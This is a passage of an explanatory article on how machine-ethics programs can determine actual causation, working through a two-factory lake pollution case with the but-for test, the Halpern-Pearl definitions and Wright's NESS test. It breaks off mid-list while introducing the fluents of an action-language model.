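# Actual causation and ethical reasoning in machines

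## Why machines that judge actions need to know what caused what

Machine ethics, or computational ethics, is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies programs able to take moral considerations into account when choosing an action. In *Éthique et causalité*, an invited lecture at a French AI conference, Bourgne (2023) says the field aims both to build ethical considerations into the decisions of AI systems and to use AI to formalise and simulate ethical reasoning. Researchers commonly write a situation and a moral rule in the same formal language, then have a program compute whether the rule permits the action.

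Under one ethical rule, an action is wrong if the harm it causes outweighs the good. To apply this rule, a program must first establish which harms the action causes. Philosophers have argued about causation since Hume in the eighteenth century without reaching agreement, and even a case as ordinary as two factories on the same lake can be hard. The disputed relation is actual causation, the relation between two particular events when one in fact caused the other. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have proposed definitions of it precise enough for a program to test, and several research groups have built such tests into programs that assess whether an action is permissible or who is responsible for a harm.

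Causation is only one obstacle to putting ethics into a program. *The Ethics of the Ethics of AI* (Powers and Ganascia, 2020), a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, lists implementing machine ethics as one of five challenges for anyone who studies the ethics of AI. The others are ambiguous concepts, estimating risks, problems of explanation and prediction in data-heavy science, and the contrast between "oppositional" and "systemic" approaches to ethics. Powers and Ganascia doubt that the usual methods of applied ethics will resolve these problems, and they see serious barriers to formalising ethics at all. Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, also gave a recorded lecture, *The Ethics of Ethics of AI*, which closes with the chapter. In it, he attributes the risk of unethical AI to the people behind the technology rather than to machines acting on their own.

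Camilo Sarmiento's doctoral project, supervised by Ganascia, illustrates what a formal system must handle. The thesis outline, SCAI's *Merging action models to non-monotonic and deontic logics in order to simulate ethical reasonings*, calls for a single program that evaluates consequences, handles deontic modalities (obligation, permission, prohibition) and resolves conflicts between norms. According to the outline, earlier systems that used logics of obligation contained no causal models, while those that modelled causes or actions made no use of deontic modalities and hardly dealt with ethical conflicts. A program needs a theory of causation to evaluate consequences, and the other two tasks also depend on it.

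### Rules about results and rules about duties

Moral philosophers commonly sort rules into two families. Consequentialist rules judge an act only by the value of its consequences. Act utilitarianism, the best-known example, forbids an act if another available act has better consequences overall. Deontological rules judge an act at least partly by duties and prohibitions that good results cannot simply outweigh, such as a professional code's ban on lying.

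Researchers have already turned a fair number of rules from both families into code. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) list about ten in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*. They conclude that the field is held back by how programs represent the situation being judged, not by the rules, and in particular that nearly all existing systems have no mechanism for working out what caused what.

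Consequentialist rules seem to require causal knowledge because they judge actions by their consequences. Only some deontological rules require it. To apply a ban on lying, a program only has to recognise a lie. But Kant's prohibition on treating a person merely as a means depends on causal structure, and so does the doctrine of double effect, which says that a harm may be permissible as a side effect when it would not be permissible as a means. A harm is a means to a good result only if it helped to bring that result about, and even a complete list of good and bad results doesn't include that information.

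The trolley problem, a thought experiment that Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, shows that moral judgments can depend on how an action causes its result. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In a later variant, the side track loops back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Pulling the lever leaves one dead and five alive in both versions, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) note in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that people typically judge it less permissible in the loop version. A program that considers only the number of deaths cannot reproduce this difference in judgment, whether or not the difference is justified.

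Judging an action requires knowledge of actual causation, also called token causation, which concerns what caused a particular event. "Her smoking caused her cancer" is a claim of this kind, whereas "Smoking causes cancer" is a claim of type causation, a general regularity. The first claim can be false even though the second is true, for example if she smoked for thirty years but asbestos caused the tumour. Halpern (2025), a computer scientist at Cornell University, writes in a talk announcement that many legal arguments have to establish actual causation in order to determine responsibility. A program that judges actions is in a similar position. It needs regularities for its forecasts, such as that untreated wastewater pollutes lakes, but its verdict concerns a particular discharge, a particular lake and the people who drink from it. Interest in actual causation extends well beyond ethics.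 Liu and Belle, in an extended abstract for a 2025 conference on autonomous agents, find it in fields from automatic software verification to reasoning about actions and knowledge.

### Two ways of avoiding the question

A programmer can build a machine that judges the bystander at the lever without reasoning about causes. Sarmiento and colleagues describe two such shortcuts and object to both.

One approach is to write the harm into the action. The programmer defines "pull the lever" as an action with the built-in effect that the person on the side track dies, and "do nothing" as an action with the built-in effect that five people die. This gives the right totals, which may be enough for a rule that only compares totals. But it fails for rules that judge the act itself. If killing is an intrinsic effect of an action, then the action is intrinsically bad by the standard of a right to life.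 Pulling the lever and doing nothing now both have the same formal description as shooting someone, so a rule against intrinsically bad acts would forbid both. Sarmiento and colleagues attribute this absurd result to the way the programmer encoded the actions, not to anything in the trolley case itself.

Writing a death into an action also creates a practical problem, separate from moral theory, because the action then fits only the scene it was written for. If the person on the side track steps off in time, the program still treats pulling the lever as killing him until the programmer edits the action. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) made a similar criticism of research that too readily embeds moral information in the program, and so gives agents "atomic answers" that miss the underlying dynamics.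 They wanted to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program, but a programmer who builds in the harm has already done the causal part of that reasoning, and only for one case.

The other shortcut keeps deaths out of the definition of the action. The program compares the state of the world before the agent acts with the state at the end, and attributes every difference to the agent. This works when there is one agent, one lever and nothing else going on. But suppose a hitman shoots the person on the side track before the bystander diverts the trolley. That person was alive at the start and is dead at the end, so the program attributes the death to the bystander, even though the person was already dead when the trolley hit. If the bystander had left the lever alone, the program would have attributed six deaths to the bystander, including that of the hitman's victim.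 Sarmiento and colleagues argue that such errors become unavoidable as soon as other agents can act and several things can happen at once, which is nearly always the case outside thought experiments.

According to Sarmiento and colleagues, both shortcuts lasted because the field practised on thought experiments. Philosophers designed those cases to isolate one feature of moral judgement, so they have few factors, few options and certain outcomes. Real decisions are messier. One example is an agent that must decide whether making a vaccine compulsory is permissible. At first the conflict is between personal liberty and collective safety. It changes if a significant part of the population is allergic to the vaccine, and changes again if most of the allergic people share a gender or an ethnicity. A programmer cannot build the verdict for each of these cases into the action "make the vaccine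 compulsory" in advance.

Their remedy is to describe how the situation unfolds. The lever affects only the trolley's movement, and a trolley that reaches a person kills that person, regardless of who sent it there. Because this description no longer ties the lever directly to the death, the program needs a test of causation to recover the connection.

A utilitarian program could avoid judging what caused what by simulating each option and comparing the final states with one another, instead of comparing each with the beginning. The hitman's victim is dead whichever way the lever points, so that death doesn't affect the comparison, and the program needn't work out who caused it. Good forecasts therefore seem to be enough for plain act utilitarianism, and the link between consequentialism and actual causation seems looser than Sarmiento and colleagues suggest. But many of the other rules on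 their list do require causal judgments. To weigh an act's bad consequences against its good ones, or to forbid acts whose consequences are all bad, a program must know which consequences the act caused. To distinguish means from side effects, it must also know how the act caused them. Comparing final states also has an awkward result when two agents each do enough to bring about the same harm: neither is at fault, because the harm occurs whatever either one does alone.

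### Judging an act that nobody has performed yet

Actual causation concerns events that have already happened. A court asks what caused a death that has occurred, but a program choosing between two actions has no such event to examine. The program can instead simulate each action. It computes the history that would follow, determines what caused what in that history as if it had already happened, and then applies the moral rule to the result.

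The simulation runs on an action language, a formal language for specifying when events can occur and what they change. In the version that Sarmiento and colleagues use, a state of the world is a list of fluents, which are true-or-false properties that can change over time, such as whether the lake is polluted. Some events are actions, which occur only if an agent decides on them. Others occur automatically as soon as their conditions hold, like the failure of a waterworks when the water is too dirty. Given a starting state and a timetable of actions, the program works out which events occur at the first step, updates the fluents, checks which further events the new state triggers, and repeats. A fluent keeps its value until an event changes it. The output is a trace, the full sequence of events and states.

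A light switch shows how this replaces the built-in effect. Somebody presses the switch, a defective circuit overheats, and a fire breaks out. A programmer wouldn't sensibly list fire among the effects of pressing a switch. In the action language, the fire is a separate event that occurs when the circuit is defective and somebody has pressed the switch, and the program has to trace the chain of causes from the fire back to that press. An event can also have fewer effects than its definition lists. If the light is already on, pressing the switch to turn it on is still an event, but it changes nothing. The program therefore tracks the effects each event actually had in the circumstances, separately from those listed in its definition. This distinction matters a good deal in cases such as a second factory dumping waste into a lake that is already too dirty to use.

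Other groups have also combined simulation with moral judgement. In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) look beyond a single simulated history to other possible versions of the scenario. They check whether the outcome would still have happened without the act, whether anything else could have led to it, whether it was avoidable in the first place, and whether the act made it unavoidable. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) start from automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They show how to extend ethical principles, which traditionally judge one action, to a whole plan. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Decision Making Contexts* (2022), the conference paper that Sarmiento and colleagues later expanded, argues that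 planning programs have to deal with causality anyway, especially when deciding whether to attribute an outcome to an agent.

A causal verdict based on a simulated history can be no more reliable than the simulation. The timetable has to include what other agents will do, and the starting state has to include the facts that matter, such as which machines are broken. Sarmiento and colleagues also assume that time moves in discrete steps and that the effects of events are certain. These are large assumptions for a program that must act in the world, but they help in testing causal definitions, because when two definitions disagree about the same simulated history, the disagreement cannot come from the simulation.

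### Two factories and a village's water

Sarmiento and colleagues built this case to show what a causal test has to handle. A village on a river gets its drinking water from a plant that treats the river water. The river flows out of a lake upstream, and water entering the lake from the mountains has a pollution indicator of zero. The plant can treat water only while this indicator stays below a certain threshold.

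Two factories can pollute the lake. One makes internet-connected speakers for an online shopping site, and the other makes medicines that some patients need to survive. Neither can start production without discharging wastewater, and in each an automated agent decides when to start. "Agent" here means only a technical system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The medicine factory normally does the lake no harm because a treatment plant cleans its wastewater first, but that plant has been out of order since the beginning of the month.

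In one version of the story, the speaker factory launches production first, and its wastewater raises the indicator to the threshold. A few hours later the medicine factory launches, and the indicator rises to twice the threshold. In the other version, both factories launch at the same time, and the indicator again reaches twice the threshold. The village is without water in both versions, and either factory's discharge alone would have been enough.

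Cases with this structure go by the name of overdetermination. The definition that Sarmiento and colleagues adopt comes from Richard Wright, a legal scholar whose work on tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, will matter again later. An injury is overdetermined if some factor other than the act in question would have sufficed to produce it without that act. Wright distinguishes two forms:

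- Preemption: one sufficient factor takes effect first and forestalls the other. This is the version in which the speaker factory launches hours ahead.
- Duplication: the sufficient factors take effect together and produce the injury jointly. This is the version with the simultaneous launch.

Sarmiento and colleagues hold that in the preemption version, the speaker factory's production caused the loss of water and the medicine factory's did not. In the duplication version, they hold that both did. They present these verdicts as intuitive, and in the duplication version the only alternative seems to be that nothing caused the village to lose its water.

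The verdict on preemption is a little less intuitive. The medicine factory's agent started production while the treatment plant was broken and doubled the pollution in the lake, yet merely because it acted late, it does not count as a cause of the harm. This makes sense if the causal question is kept narrow. The speaker factory caused the village to lose its water, and that loss was already inevitable by the time of the second launch. Whether the medicine factory's agent acted acceptably is a separate question, and so is whether it caused further harm. If the second discharge made the outage last longer, it caused the extra days, but we can't tell from the story whether it did.

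Neither shortcut from the trolley problem works here. If the programmer lists "the village loses its water" as an effect of launching the medicine factory, the program will predict a disaster every time the factory starts up, even when the treatment plant is working. Comparing the first and last states also fails. Both versions of the story begin with the same clean lake, idle factories and broken plant, and both end with twice the threshold and no drinking water. They differ only in the order of events in between. A method that compares only the first and last states must give the same answer for both versions, so if the verdicts of Sarmiento and colleagues are correct, it is wrong about at least one of them.

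A trace preserves the order of events, but it does not always show what caused what. In the action language, a discharge of polluted water occurs if there is wastewater from the speaker factory, or if there is wastewater from the medicine factory and the treatment plant is out of service. The discharge brings the lake to the threshold, which puts the waterworks out of action. After a simultaneous launch, both conditions for a discharge hold. The program can determine from the trace that a discharge occurred and that the village lost its water as a result, but it needs a definition of cause to determine which factory to credit with the discharge.

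Sarmiento and colleagues point out that pollution, suicide and economic loss all regularly involve overdetermination, and that earlier work in machine ethics avoided it, partly by not allowing two events to happen at the same time. In their own example, one factory makes speakers, a comfort good, and the other makes medicine that keeps patients alive. One could add that the speaker factory employs much of the village while the medicine factory has automated its production line, or that only one of the discharges is authorised. Any of these facts might change what each factory may permissibly do, but none affects whether its wastewater cut off the village's water. On that question, each factory has the same defence, which is true in both versions of the story: the village would have lost its water even if that factory had stayed idle.

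## Testing causation by asking what would have happened otherwise

The defence that the village would have lost its water anyway relies on the but-for test. Under this test, an act caused an outcome if and only if the outcome would not have occurred without the act. Lawyers also call it *conditio sine qua non*. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) trace the idea to Hume, who wrote that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

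The test gives sensible answers when there is only one route to the harm. Suppose the medicine factory had launched alone, with its treatment plant out of order. The village would have kept its water if the factory had not launched, or if the treatment plant had been working. The launch and the breakdown are therefore both causes, since the test allows an outcome to have more than one.

Under the but-for test, neither factory's launch caused the village to lose its water, whether the speaker factory launches first or both launch at once. If the speaker factory launches first, removing its launch would not save the lake, because the medicine factory would still start up a few hours later and pollute it. Removing the medicine factory's launch would not help either, because the lake would already be too dirty. If both launch at once, either discharge is enough, so the village would still lose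 its water if only one were removed. Sarmiento and colleagues expect readers to reject this result. Yet by their account, a good part of the few machine-ethics systems that test for causes, including work by Lindner and co-authors, use the but-for test.

If we define the harm as losing water at a particular hour, the speaker factory's early launch is a but-for cause, because without it the village would have lost its water a few hours later. But a test based on exact times also makes everything that delays a harm a cause of it. Halpern and Pearl discuss an example by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in which heavy rain in April keeps a forest from catching fire in the May thunderstorms, and lightning sets it alight in June. Without the rain there would have been no fire in June, yet the rain only delayed the fire. Exact times presumably don't help with the simultaneous launch, since one factory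 alone would have cut off the water at the same hour.

In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. But the staggered launch has no such chain, because the medicine factory would have made the lake dirty by the afternoon even if it had been clean in the morning. A chain can also link two events when the first didn't cause the second. In a story by the philosopher Ned Hall, Billy has a nonfatal disease that one dose of medicine cures, but two doses would kill him. Tuesday's doctor doesn't treat him because Monday's doctor already has, and Billy lives because he doesn't get a second dose. Each event depends on the one before, but Monday's treatment didn't save Billy's life, since he would have survived without any treatment.

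### Putting the village into equations

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for idea and change the circumstances in which it applies. For that they need an exact way to compute what would have happened, and they use a structural equation model, a set of variables with equations that show how some variables determine others. The simultaneous launch needs three variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

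- PS: the speaker factory launches production.
- PM: the medicine factory launches production.
- D: the village loses its water.

The equation for the harm is D = PS or PM. The medicine launch is enough by itself only because the treatment plant is broken. That breakdown is part of the context, the background facts the model takes as given. The context also includes whatever led both agents to launch, so PS and PM are both 1, and D is therefore also 1.

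The equals sign works in one direction, like an assignment in code, so the launches determine the water supply but not the reverse. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the program makes an intervention. It replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and solves the remaining equations. Setting PS to 0 leaves D at 1, because PM is still 1. Setting D to 0, perhaps because tankers bring water from elsewhere, leaves both launches as they were. Halpern and Pearl mostly restrict themselves to models without feedback loops, in which every intervention has exactly one solution.

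Halpern and Pearl define causation with equations that already describe causal influence. They argue that this isn't circular because the equations contain general knowledge (type causation), such as the fact that untreated wastewater pollutes lakes, and the definition uses that knowledge to determine what caused a particular event (actual causation).

### The HP definition and its three versions

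The speaker launch starts to matter once we imagine the medicine factory idle. Halpern and Pearl therefore run the but-for test under altered circumstances, which they call contingencies. The hard part is deciding which contingencies to allow, because with complete freedom one could make almost any event look like a cause. They published a first version of their definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then proposed a third. All three versions have the same three conditions for an event to be an actual cause of an outcome:

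- AC1: The event and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: The outcome depends on the event under some permitted contingency.
- AC3: The cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it satisfies the first two conditions. Without AC3, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

The versions differ only in AC2. Let X be the candidate cause and W a set of other variables. The original version allows values for W that never occurred. It requires some choice of W, some values for W and some alternative value for X such that:

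- (a) with X at the alternative value and W at the chosen values, the outcome does not occur;
- (b) with X at its actual value and W at the chosen values, the outcome does occur, even if one also resets any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

Part (a) is the but-for test under a contingency. Part (b) requires that the contingency hasn't changed the process that led from X to the outcome.

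The original version was too permissive. Hopkins and Pearl showed this with a story about a prisoner and a loaded gun that nobody fires, and a small change to the village case reveals the same fault. Let B be 1 if the treatment plant is broken and 0 if it is working, so that D = PS or (PM and B). Suppose both factories are running and the plant is working. The medicine factory's wastewater is clean by the time it reaches the lake, yet its launch still counts as a cause of the harm under the original version. This is because the original version lets us choose a contingency in which the speaker factory is idle and the treatment plant is broken, and in that contingency the village's water depends on the medicine launch.

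The updated version blocks this by strengthening part (b). The outcome must still occur when only some of the variables in W take their chosen values and the others follow their own equations. If we make the speaker factory idle but leave the treatment plant working, the medicine factory launches and the village keeps its water, so the medicine launch fails part (b) and isn't a cause.

Halpern's modified version is simpler because the variables in W must keep their actual values. An event is a cause if changing it, while holding some such set of facts fixed, prevents the outcome. Part (b) then holds automatically, because restoring X to its actual value restores the actual history. Halpern reasons that people point to what actually happened when they argue over which of two acts did the damage.

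In the ordinary case, the three versions agree that a but-for cause is a cause, since one can hold nothing fixed. Halpern proves that any event that is part of a cause under the modified version is a cause by itself under the other two, which makes the modified version the strictest.

### Both factories launch at once

When D = PS or PM and both launches equal 1, the original and updated versions count each launch as a cause. The speaker launch counts because, in the contingency where the medicine factory is idle, the village loses its water only if the speaker launch happens. The same argument works for the medicine launch.

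The modified version doesn't allow that contingency, because the medicine factory was not idle. PM has to stay at 1, so the village loses its water whatever the speaker factory does. Only changing both launches saves the water, so the cause is the pair, PS = 1 and PM = 1, and each launch is only part of a cause.

Sarmiento and colleagues hold that both launches are causes here, and Halpern's modified version matches that verdict if "cause" is read as "part of a cause". Halpern says that what we call causes in everyday language often correspond to parts of causes in his version. If each discharge had brought the lake only halfway to the threshold, the harm would have needed both, and each launch would have been a but-for cause and a full cause under every version. The modified version therefore separates harms that needed both factories from harms that needed only one, while the earlier versions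 give each launch the same label in both cases. Batusov and Soutchanski, in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, count this distinction among the improvements.

Whoever writes the moral rule has to decide whether part of a cause counts as a cause. If a rule forbids causing harm and parts don't count, two simultaneous polluters both comply with it. Counting every part creates a different problem in an example that Halpern discusses, where an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee and a bodyguard puts in an unnecessary antidote. The victim survives. Under the modified version, the antidote is not a cause of the survival, but it is part of one, together with the assassin's change of heart. A program that treated all parts as causes would credit the bodyguard with saving someone who was never in danger. Halpern doesn't find it so unreasonable to call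 the antidote part of a cause, though he accepts that intuitions may differ.

Disagreements about causation are sharper when polluters contribute unequal amounts. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are but-for causes. If 50 kilograms is enough, the case has the same structure as the simultaneous launch.

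If the fatal amount is 80 kilograms, A's pollution alone was enough and B's was not. Under the modified version, only A is a cause. Under the other two, the answer for B depends on what A could have dumped. B is not a cause if A's only options were 100 kilograms or nothing, but it is a cause if A could have dumped 50, because B's 60 would then have made the difference. It is odd for B's causal role to depend on options that A never took up, and Halpern questions whether it should. He notes that B would typically count as a contributing cause in law, and suggests handling such cases with separate measures of responsibility and blame.

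### The speaker factory launches first

The equation D = PS or PM also holds when the speaker factory launches hours ahead, so a program with only that equation will treat the staggered launch exactly like the simultaneous one. To give different verdicts, it needs a variable whose value depends on which factory did the damage.

Halpern and Pearl make this point with an example that runs through the whole literature. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's throw was accurate too, and would have shattered the bottle if hers hadn't. They add variables for whose rock hits the bottle. For the lake, we need two similar variables:

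- DS: the speaker factory's wastewater brings the lake to the threshold.
- DM: the medicine factory's wastewater brings the lake to the threshold.

The equations are DS = PS, DM = PM and not DS, and D = DS or DM. The middle one means that the medicine factory's wastewater can bring the lake to the threshold only if the speaker factory's has not already done so. Four histories are enough to show how the modified version works:

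| History | PS | PM | DS | DM | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No speaker launch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No speaker launch, DM held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No medicine launch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the plain but-for test, which the speaker launch fails. The third row holds DM at its actual value of 0, meaning that the medicine factory's wastewater did not bring the lake to the threshold. With DM held at 0, the village keeps its water if the speaker factory stays idle, so the speaker launch is a cause. The medicine launch is neither a cause nor part of one, because without it the lake is still at the threshold, no matter which other variables are held at their actual values.

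The updated version gives the same verdicts for different reasons. Under this version, the speaker launch is a cause under the contingency that the medicine factory is idle. The corresponding argument for the medicine launch fails part (b), because the village still has water when the speaker factory is idle, the medicine factory is running, and DM is reset to its actual value of 0.

### The history that the equations rule out

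In the third row of the table, the medicine factory pours untreated wastewater into a clean lake and the lake stays usable, even though DM should be 1 under the model's own equation. Sarmiento and colleagues object that such histories bring non-factual elements into the causal inquiry. They quote Halpern, who was himself uneasy about the matching step in the rock-throwing example. In 2018 he described himself as "sort of violating the way the world works", but added that he seemed to need the step and had tried many other definitions.

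The objection matters to them because they follow Wright's view that whether someone's conduct caused an injury is purely a question of fact, even though policy considerations affect the other stages of deciding liability. A verdict that depends on a history the model excludes doesn't look like a finding of fact.

One defence of the HP definition is that every intervention overrides an equation, including the one in the plain but-for test. At the speaker factory, for example, that test sets aside the agent's reasons for launching. Another defence is that a history can conflict with the equations without being physically impossible. Halpern and Pearl consider a house that burns down in one fire while a second fire approaches, and imagine firefighters arriving after the first fire and before the second. Similarly, a crew might have blocked the medicine factory's outflow before its wastewater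 reached the lake, though the model includes no crew because there wasn't one.

This removes much of the strangeness, but DM was 0 because the speaker factory had already polluted the lake, and the third row keeps DM at 0 while removing the reason for it. The HP definition still needs this row to tell preemption from duplication. Halpern and Pearl let a modeller exclude absurd settings of the variables, such as one in which a rock hits a bottle without breaking it. If we exclude the third row as absurd, the difference between the two versions of the story disappears. Even when the speaker factory goes first, each launch becomes a cause of the harm under the updated definition, and the two launches become a joint cause under the modified definition.

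I think it is fair to count this against the definition as an explanation, though less so as a method of calculation. -

A program can compute the third row as easily as the others, and doing so gives the intended verdicts. But the villagers would get a rather contrived reason for blaming the speaker factory, when the simple reason is that its wastewater got there first.

Sarmiento and colleagues also object that choosing among definitions in the HP family amounts to a policy choice. These definitions all test for dependence under an intervention that meets certain conditions, but they differ over what the conditions should be. Batusov and Soutchanski likewise see no objective criteria for selecting contingencies, and they take the competition between proposals as a symptom of this lack. They quote a 2016 book in which Halpern wrote that "the jury is still out" on the right definition. In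 his 2015 paper, Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and he tries only to show that his is useful.

A programmer who chooses a definition in advance applies the same test to both factories, rather than adjusting it to suit a particular defendant. But the choice can still favour one side. Under a rule against causing harm, the modified definition is more lenient towards simultaneous polluters than the updated one, unless the rule also covers parts of causes.

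### Who chooses the variables

Under the HP definition, whether something counts as a cause always depends on the model. In the staggered launch, the model with three variables treats the factories alike, but the model with five does not. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a feature because they think the argument should be about which model better represents the situation. They compare it to a murder trial in which two people fired. A lawyer shows whose shot killed the victim with evidence such as the side from which the bullet entered, and a model needs a variable for that evidence.

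A model can distinguish the two launches without DS and DM, which might seem to write the answer into it. Halpern and Pearl address the same worry about the rocks with a model that tracks the bottle over time and has no variable for whose rock hit it. A similar model of the village records, at each hour, whether the lake is at the threshold and whether the waterworks breaks down. At every hour, the waterworks breaks down if the lake is at the threshold and the waterworks is still running. No breakdown occurs at the hour of the medicine launch, because the waterworks has already failed. If we hold fixed that no breakdown occurs at that hour and remove the speaker launch, the village keeps its water. In this model, the speaker launch is a cause and the medicine launch isn't.

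But this works only if the model includes the waterworks. If the model tracks only the state of the lake, the lake is at the threshold at both hours, and holding any fact fixed would not separate the factories. Under the modified version, the two launches are then a joint cause again.

The simultaneous launch is more worrying. We can add a variable, M, which is 1 if *only* the medicine factory launches, and write D = PS or M. These equations are true, and they predict the same outcome as D = PS or PM for every combination of launches. Both factories launched, so M was 0. If we hold M at 0 and remove the speaker launch, the village keeps its water. The speaker launch is now the only cause, and the medicine launch isn't part of any cause. If we instead add three variables, for "only speakers", "only medicines" and "both", each launch becomes a full cause under the modified version.

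Halpern discusses both constructions, using a forest fire with a lightning strike and a dropped match, and defends the results. Including variables for how the fire came about suggests that we care how it came about. Including a special variable for only one of the two factors suggests that we care only whether the other was responsible. This is a reasonable account of how a person's interests shape a causal question. It is more worrying in a program that supervises factories, because an engineer at the medicine company could choose variables that clear the company of blame without writing a false equation.

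Deciding what belongs to the context gives the modeller similar power, because only variables with equations of their own can be causes. While the broken treatment plant is part of the context, it cannot be a cause. If the modeller gives it a variable, the breakdown in the simultaneous launch becomes a cause under the updated version and part of a cause under the modified one. The programmer's choice therefore matters to whoever was supposed to repair the plant. Halpern and Pearl offer some rules of thumb, such as including enough variables to express every situation the modeller considers reasonable. They admit that they have no general theory of how to choose variables and that the choice is ultimately subjective.

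Batusov and Soutchanski attribute part of the problem to structural equation models, which have no built-in notion of time and represent a passing event and a lasting condition in the same way. They instead use the situation calculus, a logical language that describes the world as the result of a sequence of actions. In their account, the basic cause of an outcome is the action that made it true, provided it stayed true afterward. Earlier actions that set up the conditions for this are further causes. This approach needs no contingencies for the staggered launch, because the speaker factory acted first. The simultaneous launch is harder because actions in their language happen one at a time. A program would have to try both orders and would identify a different factory as the cause in each.

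A richer language doesn't by itself fix the counterfactual test. In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, Liu and Belle (2025) remove an opening stretch of the history, delete any later actions that this makes impossible, and check whether the outcome still occurs. If the history is the speaker launch followed by the medicine launch, the speaker launch alone doesn't pass, because without it the medicine factory can still start up and the village still loses its water. Liu and Belle don't claim that their account is strictly better than others, and they note that outcomes with alternative sufficient conditions remain a common difficulty. Sarmiento and colleagues also describe events in time, but they replace the counterfactual test with Wright's NESS test, which looks for a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm.

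## Testing causation by sufficient sets of conditions

Each factory's defence is that the village would have lost its water anyway. *Causation in Tort Law* (Wright, 1985) proposed a test that makes this defence irrelevant, called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, a condition was a cause of an outcome if and only if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually held beforehand and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that condition.

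After a simultaneous launch there are two such sets. The speaker launch was enough to deprive the village of water given background facts such as the river flowing out of the lake, and those facts alone would not have been enough. The medicine launch and the broken treatment plant were also enough together, but not separately. Both launches and the broken plant are therefore causes. The but-for test requires the harm itself to depend on the act, while NESS requires only that the sufficiency of one set depend on it, no matter how many other sufficient sets there are. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) explains that Wright calls the NESS requirement weak necessity and but-for dependence strong necessity.

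The test also covers harms with many small contributors. According to Wikisum's *Causation in tort law*, anonymous reading notes on the article, Wright used an example in which seven polluters each discharge one unit and five units are enough to cause the harm. No single discharge is necessary or sufficient for the harm. But any five discharges are just enough to cause it, and each is necessary to that set of five, so all seven polluters are causes. Under Halpern's modified HP definition, the causes would be groups of three polluters, because the harm disappears only if at least three stop.

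NESS is a regularity theory. Such theories descend from a different remark of Hume's, that a cause is an object followed by another, where all similar objects are followed by similar results. Sarmiento and colleagues place Wright close to two later philosophers in this line, John Stuart Mill and J. L. Mackie. Mill held that several sets of conditions can each be enough for the same effect, though he used the word "cause" only for the whole set. Mackie treated each element of the set as a cause.

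Wright requires the set to be "enough" for the outcome in a sense he calls causal sufficiency. The set must meet all the conditions of a causal law, an empirical generalisation that runs from conditions to consequence and not the reverse. Logical deduction is not sufficient because it can run from effect to cause. If the waterworks fails only when the lake is too dirty, one can deduce a dirty lake from a failed waterworks, but the failure didn't dirty the lake.

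In the staggered launch case, the test's result depends on what the law includes. Sarmiento and colleagues write that only the set with the speaker launch has all its conditions met. But the medicine factory also launched, and its treatment plant was broken, so the conditions they list for the other set were met too. That set fails only if the law also requires that the lake was still below the threshold when the medicine wastewater arrived. This requirement is reasonable, because wastewater can't push a lake over a threshold the lake has already reached. But it has to come from the description of the world, because the wording of the test doesn't include it.

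### The place of causation in a lawsuit

Wright designed NESS for one stage of a tort case. He divides the question of whether a defendant is legally responsible for an injury into three inquiries:

- Tortious conduct: whether the defendant did something that could lead to liability, such as acting negligently.
- Causation: whether that conduct contributed to the injury.
- Proximate cause: whether the injury's other causes reduce or remove the defendant's liability.

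In the medicine factory case, the conduct inquiry would be about whether it was negligent to launch with the treatment plant out of order. The causal inquiry would be about whether the launch contributed to the loss of water, and the proximate-cause inquiry about whether the speaker factory's part in the harm relieves the medicine factory of responsibility. Wright regards only the causal inquiry as purely factual.

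Legal vocabulary blurs this division. Wright observed that "the cause" is often short for "the responsible cause", and Wright and Puppe (2016) discuss the ambiguity of causal language in ordinary speech and law. The term "proximate cause" is particularly misleading. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)* explains that it concerns whether the law should hold the defendant responsible, and that the defendant's act need not be the cause nearest to the injury in space or time.

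NESS has not replaced the older but-for test in court. Robertson (2009) considers it fully satisfactory in most cases to require the plaintiff to prove but-for causation. The two tests give different results in the remaining cases, many of which involve overdetermination.

Sarmiento and colleagues want the same division in a machine. One component should establish the causes, and others should apply moral rules to them, so that the causal answer does not depend on which moral rules the others use.

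### The village as a system of events and states

A trace already contains the order of events, so Sarmiento and colleagues define causes directly on traces instead of translating the story into structural equations. Their action language allows simultaneous events, unlike the deterministic core of PDDL, a widely used planning language. They were responding partly to Batusov and Soutchanski, who had written that modeling many popular, seemingly simple examples of causation faithfully requires time, concurrent actions and "natural actions". Natural actions occur without anyone's decision, and Sarmiento and colleagues call them exogenous events.

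S(t) is the state at time t, and E(t) is the set of events that turn it into S(t+1). Each event has preconditions, which must hold for it to be possible, and triggering conditions, which make it occur. An exogenous event's triggering conditions are the same as its preconditions, but an action's also include the agent's decision. If two simultaneous events would give the same fluent opposite values, a priority order determines which one occurs.

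Five fluents are enough for the causal part of the village case:

- WS: there is wastewater from the speaker factory.
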